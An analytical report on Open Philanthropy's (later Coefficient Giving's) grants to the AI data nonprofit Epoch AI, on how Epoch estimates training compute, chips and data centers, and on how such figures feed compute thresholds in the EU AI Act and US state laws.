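# Open Philanthropy's funding of Epoch AI and of data for AI governance

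## The grants: who paid for the data, how much and for what

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organization that collects and publishes data about artificial intelligence: how much computation goes into training models, which chips and data centers companies build, what all of this costs, and how quickly AI systems improve. Governments, journalists and AI companies use its figures, as do people who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that aim to keep AI from doing serious harm. Most of Epoch's donated money comes from the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and also funds a large body of work on preventing AI catastrophes.

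### Epoch and its funder

Epoch started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. In 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper on the training compute of more than a hundred systems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Economist, the OECD and the statistics site Our World in Data all used the paper. Later that year seven founders, including the director, Jaime Sevilla, turned the project into an organization. They wanted to find out when and how "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive, and they hoped the answers would guide grantmakers, policymakers and researchers.

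From the beginning, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy advised Epoch, and Epoch's founders counted Open Philanthropy among their close collaborators. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* lists a paper that Epoch wrote with Open Philanthropy and UC Berkeley on cheap ways to improve a model after training. At the time, Epoch was also basing its own model of AI and economic growth on an earlier one by Davidson. By January 2026 Davidson was on Epoch's board, as Epoch AI (2026) disclosed in its review of the previous year. In its early years Epoch had no charitable status of its own, so Rethink Priorities, a research group that was an established charity, took in money on its behalf as its fiscal sponsor. Epoch became a separate charity in early 2025.

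Most of the money Open Philanthropy directs comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which pays for grants that Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given more than $4 billion through this arrangement. The name change accompanied a plan to work with more donors besides the couple. Such donors had already supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Epoch's donor list names only Coefficient Giving, so it does not show whose money paid for the 2026 grants.

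### Why a program on AI risk pays for statistics

Open Philanthropy placed the first grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*), and did the same with the next three grants it described publicly. The fullest public account of why a program on catastrophic risk would fund statistics on AI is Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. The grantmaker thinks that AI could soon cause catastrophic harm, for example within the next fifteen years. It asked for research on AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of ability), on how abruptly progress might come, and on the general course of AI development, on the grounds that such knowledge helps people prepare. Work without a likely bearing on global catastrophe was ineligible.

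The argument seems to be that which safeguards to fund, and how urgently, depends on when dangerous systems will arrive, which in turn depends on how fast computation and spending grow and methods improve. By this reasoning, someone has to measure these trends, and companies have little reason to publish the numbers.

This call for proposals is limited evidence, because it closed more than three years after the first Epoch grant and Coefficient Giving advised existing grantees to contact their grant investigator directly. Better evidence comes from Luke Muehlhauser, the managing director for AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving. In his response to Epoch's 2025 user survey, he called AI timelines a key crux for the grantmaker's AI strategy and said that, for an updated analysis of them, Epoch's reports had been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates". Epoch AI printed the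 remark in its annual review as a testimonial, and testimonials are selected for praise, so it is weak evidence of quality. But it is specific enough to be quite good evidence that the funder uses the public good it pays for.

On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, so it does not officially share the funder's purpose. It also concedes that many of its projects may help advance the state of the art, which matters for a funder that fears the technology. One worry at Epoch's launch was that publicity about the gains from larger models would draw more money into building them. Epoch's staff answered that the big companies already had huge incentives, and that people working on safety would benefit from seeing the best available estimates. This answer is convincing for the big companies, which know their own training runs better than Epoch does,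 but less obviously right for investors and governments, who learn a good deal from Epoch and can also put money into AI.

### Nine grants

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more. Nine of them come from Open Philanthropy or, after the renaming, Coefficient Giving.

| Date in Epoch's list | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
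| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public Data Center Tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

General support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, makes up about 92 percent of the total. Coefficient Giving holds such grants to a higher standard than grants for single projects, and expects recipients' plans to stay close to what they have already done well. It also prefers to give new grantees between $200,000 and $2 million a year at first, and to consider a larger grant once it has seen results. Epoch's grants fit that pattern, with just under $2 million in 2022 and nearly $7 million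 ten months later. Open Philanthropy wrote of the 2023 general support grant that Epoch studies trends in machine learning to understand the pace of progress and to help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects.

The grants for named projects are small by comparison. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and the tracker is a public database of large AI data centers. Open Philanthropy used "worldview investigations" to mean research into big, contested questions that shape its giving, such as how soon transformative AI might come. It described the $188,558 as support for "its" worldview investigations, where "its" could refer to Epoch or to Open Philanthropy. If it referred to Open Philanthropy, the grant was closer to commissioned research than to a gift.

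Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the $4,132,488 grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch's list does, and gives its term as two years. The amounts match to the dollar, so this is almost certainly one grant with two dates. Someone may have redrawn the paperwork when Epoch left its fiscal sponsor at about that time, but that is a guess. The discrepancy does not affect the total, but it does affect estimates of how much Epoch depended on Open Philanthropy each year.

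The October 2026 grant accounts for 47.5 percent of the total of about $47.8 million. Epoch spent $5 million in all of 2025, and at that rate the grant would last about four and a half years. It will probably run out sooner, since spending had risen by 70 percent in a year.

### How much of Epoch's income this is

The other listed donors gave about $2.2 million in total, counting only donations for which Epoch states an amount. The largest were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000 in two grants, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000. Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving account for roughly 96 percent of listed donations. Without the latest grant, from October 2026, their share would still be about 93 percent.

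These percentages describe donations, but Epoch also has other income. It does paid work for AI companies, governments and investors, and it receives gifts too small for the list. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, paid for a pilot of a new FrontierMath benchmark in December 2025, but Epoch doesn't give the amount. Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks in its reserves, and any gains on them would be income too.

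Epoch's annual reports allow a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of all the money Epoch raised. In 2023 Epoch raised a little over $7 million, and Open Philanthropy's two grants that year total $7.1 million, so practically all of it came from Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* gives the sum raised from "donors and collaborators" in 2024 as $7 million, of which the April 2024 grant would be 59 percent. In 2025 Epoch raised $10.3 million, of which Open Philanthropy's grants would be 83 percent. Epoch does not explain whether "raised" means promised or received, so each of these shares could be off by a fair amount. The totals also help with the disputed date of the $4.1 million grant. If it belonged to 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants for that year would total $12.7 million, more than Epoch says it raised from everyone. Epoch's own date of 2024 therefore fits its accounts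 better, unless it books long grants in installments.

In 2024, the year of the dip, some $2.9 million of Epoch's money came from sources other than Open Philanthropy, but the list of donors has only one other gift dated that year, of $80,000. Part of the gap may be donations totaling $1.2 million that Epoch secured in 2024 but dated January 2025. Much of the rest was presumably contract income, since OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath around then.

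The tax filings available so far do not show Epoch's full funding or its donors. Epoch's first return, for 2024, appears on *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a page on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit returns. It shows revenue of $180,010, with $100,000 from fees for services and $80,010 from contributions. That is less than 3% of the $7 million that Epoch reported raising that year. Epoch had not yet separated from its sponsor, so most of the money must have passed through the sponsor's books. A return for 2025 would give a fuller revenue total, but probably not a breakdown by donor, because the public copy of the 2024 return withholds contributors' names and amounts.

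Epoch has wanted a broader funding base for years. In its report on 2023, it set a goal of finding one or two additional funders to "solidify the independence and continuity of the organization", and mentioned an application to the National Science Foundation. It repeated its wish for a broader base a year later. New donors contributed in 2025, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $26.1 million, while other listed donors gave $646,000. In January 2026, Epoch had been looking for $3 million and thought it could use another $10 million, so Coefficient Giving gave about twice the combined amount.

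*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post from inside Coefficient Giving, forecasts about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus further money from dozens of other funders. Epoch's grants for that year equal less than 3 percent of the Good Ventures forecast. Dropping Epoch would barely change the funder's budget, but Epoch would have to shrink drastically or quickly find a replacement.

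### Other producers of AI data

Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, leads work on trends in AI and computing that received this kind of money before Epoch did. He also advised Epoch when it was founded. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* dates the first grant for his work to November 2020, before Epoch existed even as a volunteer project, and gives the amount as $275,344. Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, which later updated the figure to $550,688, exactly double.

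In March 2022, three months before Epoch's first grant, the MIT group received a much larger grant of $13,277,348 over four years to hire staff and expand the lab, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)* lists another $2,911,324 in July 2023, also over four years, and Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)* lists a gift of $3,600,000. In all, the group's grants total about $20.3 million. Epoch's grants up to April 2025 total $21.8 million, so for some years the funder backed the two groups on nearly the same scale. On these figures, Epoch's funding became clearly larger only in 2026.

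Epoch has worked on all the subjects covered by the first MIT grant, which paid for data on the performance and compute use of machine learning methods, models of what deep learning projects cost, and research on how better algorithms affect economic growth. The two groups differ more in the form of their work. Thompson's grants support research at a university, while Epoch maintains and updates databases of named models, chips and data centers. In 2025 Epoch published 38 short "data insights", compared with 14 reports and papers. Someone who needs to know how large last month's models were will get more from a database than from an academic study, but either group could study how much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms.

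The MIT grants also drew an objection that could be raised against the Epoch grants. *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the lab's research; the figure in the title matches the sum of the grants through July 2023. A commenter replied that the critic had cited only two papers, neither of which Open Philanthropy had funded, and that much of the funded work might not have started or come out yet. Both are good replies to the criticism. The commenter also argued that these were never "AI safety" grants, since modeling trends is useful for safety but "somewhat upstream" of it. This description is fair, but it concedes that data on AI trends reduce risk only when somebody makes a different decision because of them. A funder whose first criterion is a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk has to believe that this will happen.

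Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants for other kinds of measurement. It gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for Graham Neubig's work on a benchmark for large language models, which yields test scores but no data on computation or cost. In mid-2025, Open Philanthropy's grant database also listed a separate forecasting program, which included $356,000 for a company called FutureSearch to automate the production of forecasting questions. Counting only the AI risk program could therefore understate the funder's spending on knowledge about the future of AI.

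### Terms, reasons and influence

The funder's public descriptions of the Epoch grants are two or three sentences each. They leave out the grant agreement, any conditions or reporting duties, and the grant investigator's internal case for the money. At least some of the funder's descriptions are also agreed with the grantee. MIT's staff, for example, reviewed the page on their first grant before Open Philanthropy published it. Epoch lists the $22.7 million grant of October 2026 under general support, with only the month and amount and not the number of years the money is to cover.

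It is harder to tell whether the money has shaped what Epoch publishes, especially with general support, because no particular output is credited to the funder and so none can be compared with the rest. A funder can also end up with grantees whose work suits it without asking anyone to change a sentence, by picking groups whose past work it finds useful and paying them for more of the same. This is roughly what Coefficient Giving says it does with general support. The payments would look the same if it had pressured the groups. Telling the two apart would require the agreements and correspondence, or cases in which Epoch published something that its main funder had reason to dislike.

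## The measurements: how the estimates are made and how reliable they are

Epoch's best-known numbers are estimates of how much computation AI companies used to train each model. The companies know these totals but seldom publish them, so Epoch has to reconstruct them from other facts, such as the size of a model or the number of chips its developer used. It measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. The largest training runs need more than 10^25 FLOP.

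### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, a forward pass produces a prediction and a backward pass calculates how to correct the parameters.

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much, for a reason given in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Each layer of the network needs two calculations, and each of them is about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can continue to the layer before. That makes four operations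 per parameter, and adding the forward pass gives six:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" is there because many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula because Meta published the details. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. The formula's estimate is therefore only about 6 percent too low. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, is a co-author of the study.

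The estimate is too low mainly because it leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another and needs more computation as texts get longer. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and very long ones for only about 5 percent of it, so the omission had little effect on the estimate. A developer who trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need a more detailed formula.

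### Counting the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

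The guide works through the example of iGPT-L, an image model from 2020. Its developer said that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. Epoch multiplies this by the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, by the 86,400 seconds in a day and by a utilization of 30 percent, and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch assumed the utilization. It also assumed that the developer used 16-bit numbers, which affects the peak speed because chips typically run about twice as fast when numerical precision is halved. For MedBERT, which was trained for a week on a single chip, unreported settings of this kind could change the estimate by a factor of four.

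The chip formula also gives a rough check on the figure for Llama. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have taken about 67 days, which is plausible because large training runs usually take two to four months.

Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the chip method usually requires a guess about utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the chip method for regulators, partly because companies are more secretive about their model designs and dataset sizes than about their hardware use. They report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs.

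This is good evidence that the arithmetic works. But the comparison comes from earlier work by Sevilla and others, so it is not an outside check, and it can cover only models whose developers disclosed a fair amount. We can't learn much from it about estimates for companies that disclose almost nothing, and those companies now build many of the most capable models.

### When a company discloses neither

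When a model's training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch collects models with known training compute and known scores on many benchmarks, and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute. It then uses these curves to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. It checks the result by repeating the estimate with some of the scores held out. It also considers what is known about the developer's computing resources.

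Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores assumes that its developer trains about as efficiently as the companies used for comparison. If the developer has found better training methods, its model will score higher at the same compute, and the estimate will be too high. To reduce this error in its estimates of leading 2024 models, Epoch used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. This helps, but it requires Epoch to know roughly how efficient the developer's training is, which is part of what the developer keeps secret. Epoch also warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

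Epoch labels its entries by how far off they might be. Each label stands for a 90 percent confidence interval.

| Label | Possible error, in either direction | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Reported figures, or a guess about utilization only |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further gaps, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Credible ranges for most of the inputs |

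Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry because the estimate rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. With a Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. The label reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate is sometimes more reliable than its label suggests. Still, anyone checking whether a particular model crossed a compute threshold should be careful with estimates labeled below Confident, and even a Confident estimate can't settle a close case.

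### How fast training compute has grown

Trends are much more reliable than single entries. The training compute of the largest models grew four- to five-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. For models that ranked among the ten largest, Epoch AI's central estimate is 4.17-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 3.74 to 4.62. At that rate, training compute grows about 5,000-fold in six years, so a tenfold error in the estimate for one model hardly affects the trend.

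Three things drove the growth:

| Component | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Training time | 1.53× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× |

The growth rates of the three inputs multiply to about 3.6, which is less than 4.17 because Epoch lacks some of the inputs for some models. For models with all three inputs, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, so the two calculations agree well enough. Utilization may also have improved by about 10 percent a year, but Epoch left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

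The result also stays about the same when the analysis uses the top five or fifteen models, or starts a year earlier or later. These tests can't rule out an error that grows over time. If companies become more secretive and more efficient at the same time, estimates from benchmark scores could be increasingly too high, and the trend would look steeper than it was.

Not all of the components can keep growing. Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that training runs will ever last more than a year. If their length keeps growing 1.53 times a year, a three-month run will reach a year in a little over three years. After that, training compute would grow only about 2.4 times a year if the number and speed of chips kept increasing at their historical rates.

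By 2025 there were signs that growth in training compute was slowing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. It was getting large gains from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned from text. Epoch AI explained that post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. It saw GPT-5 as part of a wider pattern in which the compute of leading models had grown more slowly than one might have expected a year earlier. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but it would still be unwise to assume that the growth rate from 2018 to 2024 applies to 2026.

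### Algorithmic progress and the problem of scale

Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. This algorithmic progress is harder to measure than progress in hardware. The usual historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch and MIT. They looked at how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in standard tests, then fitted an equation in which performance depends on model size, the amount of data and the year. They counted improvement that size and data couldn't explain as algorithmic progress.

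"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The factor would be 5.3 if the halving time were 5 months and 1.8 if it were 14 months, a difference that becomes large after a few years.

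A single rate of progress makes sense only if a better method saves about the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and many methods don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as the ordinary design at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25.

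In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's effect, and these explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the remaining gap came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. After allowing for this, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

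Neil Thompson, whose MIT group has also received money from Open Philanthropy, co-wrote both papers. The later paper shows that the earlier total poorly describes progress in small models, but not that it was badly wrong for large ones. It also means that compute growth and algorithmic progress are not really separate, since part of the "algorithmic" gain appeared only because companies were building larger models. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow as well.

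How much scale dependence matters for forecasts is disputed. Davidson, who was on Epoch's board as of January 2026, discusses a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software and so speed up their own improvement without needing more hardware. Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods make this less likely, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably remeasure their progress every few months. This is a guess about what companies do internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. Epoch has discussed scale dependence in its own essays, including *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Davidson links to.

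In 2025 Erben and colleagues still thought that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, though they said the uncertainty was high. They pointed out that experiments on efficiency at the largest scales are prohibitively expensive. Only the leading companies can afford them, so outsiders have to wait for those companies to disclose their results.

### Chips and data centers

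Epoch estimates the world's supply of AI chips mainly from chipmakers' financial reports, other company disclosures and analysts' estimates. For large data centers, it uses satellite images, building permits and public announcements. This evidence is harder for companies to withhold than evidence about models. They can keep quiet about a training run, but a data center that uses as much power as a small town is hard to hide, and listed chipmakers have to report their revenue.

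To estimate how much power a cluster of chips needs, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a separate guide from the one on models, multiplies the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by a factor for the rest of the server and another for cooling and other losses in the building. The server factor is 1.82, based on an Nvidia server that draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which its eight H100 chips account for 5.6. With a building factor of 1.08, Epoch's value for 2025, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 138 megawatts. Reversing the calculation gives the number of chips a site's power supply could support, though the site may not be full. Epoch couldn't find the rated power for some Chinese chips and one of Google's.

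Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had been doubling about every nine months. It had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. They found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. They also reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

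These figures measure raw speed, which can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Newer chips are better at running models than you would expect from their FLOP per second. You also can't tell from the size of a company's chip stock how much of it goes to training one model, to experiments and to serving customers.

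### A disclosure from Anthropic

In early December 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to check their guesses when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models since the first Claude (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The article also says that the models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and that "in many cases they used considerably less" (quoted in part in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on social media that this applied to most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. According to backslashN, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

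Anthropic did not give a number for each model, so nobody can use the statement to check Epoch's individual estimates. An estimate of 3 × 10^26 for a particular Claude model might be wrong, or the model might be one of the exceptions.

One can at least compare the statement with Epoch's trend. If a developer had matched Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024 and then increased its training compute by 4.17 times a year, it would have used about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026, more than six times Anthropic's ceiling. This doesn't refute the trend, which describes the models with the most compute, not those with the best scores. Most Claude models may not be among those with the most compute. But many people have used the trend to estimate how much compute a leading model needs, and for that purpose it was far too high.

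Some other outside guesses have held up better than others. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, named increased training compute as a likely factor in the model's jump in ability. That could still be right. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind and replied to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but cut that by about three quarters after the disclosure.

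An error of a factor of four would fall outside Epoch's range for a Confident estimate but well inside its range for a Likely one, so it is about the size of error Epoch warns of when important details are missing. The direction of the error should worry estimators more. McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and this had happened before. In 2025, as Simon Willison noted, the company contacted the writer Ethan Mollick to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If outsiders infer compute from how good a model is, and Anthropic's methods are unusually efficient, they will overestimate every time, and averaging over more models won't correct the error.

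Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved very quickly. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress now dominates the growth in capabilities, so total training compute is a much worse guide than before to what a model can do. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Erben and colleagues a year earlier that compute was still growing faster than algorithms were improving. Kaplan has seen data that they had not, but Anthropic has a stake in the question because it wants a lower compute threshold in law.

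The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, avoids the problem because it needs no estimate of compute. Anthropic uses an internal version of it. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the public index in November 2026, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. But a model can get a score only after someone has built and tested it, whereas its training compute can be estimated in advance.

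机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data. An estimate for a single training run includes little of that compute, but Epoch's measurements of chip sales and data centers include the chips used for it.

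## From data to policy: compute thresholds, timelines and other debates

Several governments now use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold after its own assessment.

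California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). California's definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train one model of this size, and a "large" one if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's law inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

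### Where the numbers came from

Some secondary websites credit Epoch with the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which required developers to report their largest training runs. If Epoch's data had produced these numbers, that would be striking evidence of its influence, but the link is not established without a statement from the order's drafters or a memo citing Epoch.

A little evidence suggests that Epoch had no direct role in setting the EU's figure. Epoch's director, Sevilla, co-wrote the 2025 study of the EU threshold with Erben and others, and they say only that lawmakers "likely" chose 10^25 to catch models as capable as the best ones at the time of drafting. If Epoch had supplied the number, Sevilla would presumably have known why lawmakers chose it.

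A looser connection between Epoch's data and the compute thresholds is more plausible. Epoch's 2022 paper was one of the few public collections of training compute estimates when governments began to write these rules, and anyone choosing a threshold needed to know roughly which models would fall on each side of it.

### The study for the European Commission

That 2025 study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, is the best-documented case of Epoch's data reaching a policymaker. Two of its four authors, Sevilla and Lennart Heim, co-founded Epoch. The Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited a pool of 15 outside experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025 in close contact with the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The pool produced six studies, on subjects such as defining a general-purpose model and using benchmarks to find risky ones. The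 editors stress that the opinions are the experts' and not the Commission's.

Some of the numbers behind the study's proposals came from Epoch's data. For 23 models in Epoch's database, the authors could estimate training compute both from the model's design and from the hardware, and the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would typically lie within a factor of 1.18 of each. They rounded that margin up to 20 percent and suggested that developers need not track in detail any techniques that together use less than that share of training compute.

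The study's projection of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP is far less precise. The authors used Epoch's data to project the cumulative number for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across all three dates, the projections range from 25 to 2,007 models. The low figure is presumably for August 2025 and the high one for August 2026, but even so, the range is too wide for a regulator to use in deciding how many people to hire.

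By spring 2026, the lower part of the range looked more realistic. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that "tens of models" were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, which is a lot for a new regulator but far fewer than 2,007. An exact count would still depend on how one treats undisclosed models and frequent updates.

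Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, target the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. They thought that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators would lack the staff to assess them all. But they wrote that 10^25 might be reasonable if the EU wanted to cover a wider range of models.

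The worry about staff was fair. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. That is nearly two people per model if there are 20 models, but if there are several hundred, each person would have to cover about ten or more. However, the Act requires developers to evaluate their own models, and many developers have several models with similar paperwork, so the number of models overstates the regulator's work.

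The Commission does not seem to have followed the main recommendation. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026. Rijo still gave the EU's threshold as 10^25 that month.

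The experts may have had more effect on the details. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre announced that the pool's work had informed the Commission's guidelines on which developers the rules cover. This is better evidence of influence than a citation, because the Commission's research service organized the work and described how the Commission had used it. But "informed" is vague, and the announcement does not identify any provision that would have been different without the study on compute, let alone without Epoch's data.

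### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

The case for regular reviews rests on the growth of training compute, which Erben and colleagues put at four- to five-fold a year. Suppose that the largest training run uses exactly as much compute as the legal line allows. The time until the largest run uses ten times as much is:

years to grow tenfold = log(10) / log(yearly growth)

At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold increase in training compute takes 1.66 years, or about 20 months. At fivefold growth, it takes 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore give the EU less than two years before the largest runs exceeded the new threshold by as much as they had exceeded the old one. With reviews every six months, training compute would roughly double between reviews, which seems manageable.

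In mid-2024, Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the EU's compute threshold. On the same trend, the largest training runs would have reached the proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, months before the study came out.

The study also discusses a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. The law would then depend on estimates like Epoch's. If outsiders overestimated the largest run by a factor of four, the threshold would be four times too high. Erben and colleagues also warn that companies could disclose information strategically to move the threshold.

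The 10^26 FLOP threshold may now be too high. Growth in training compute appears to have slowed, and Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. California's law would still treat Anthropic as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded the threshold. It would not cover a rival that built equally capable models without exceeding it.

### What a compute line misses

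Compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it to some extent from the hardware. It is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Critics of compute thresholds mostly question whether training compute is still a good enough indicator of what a model can do.

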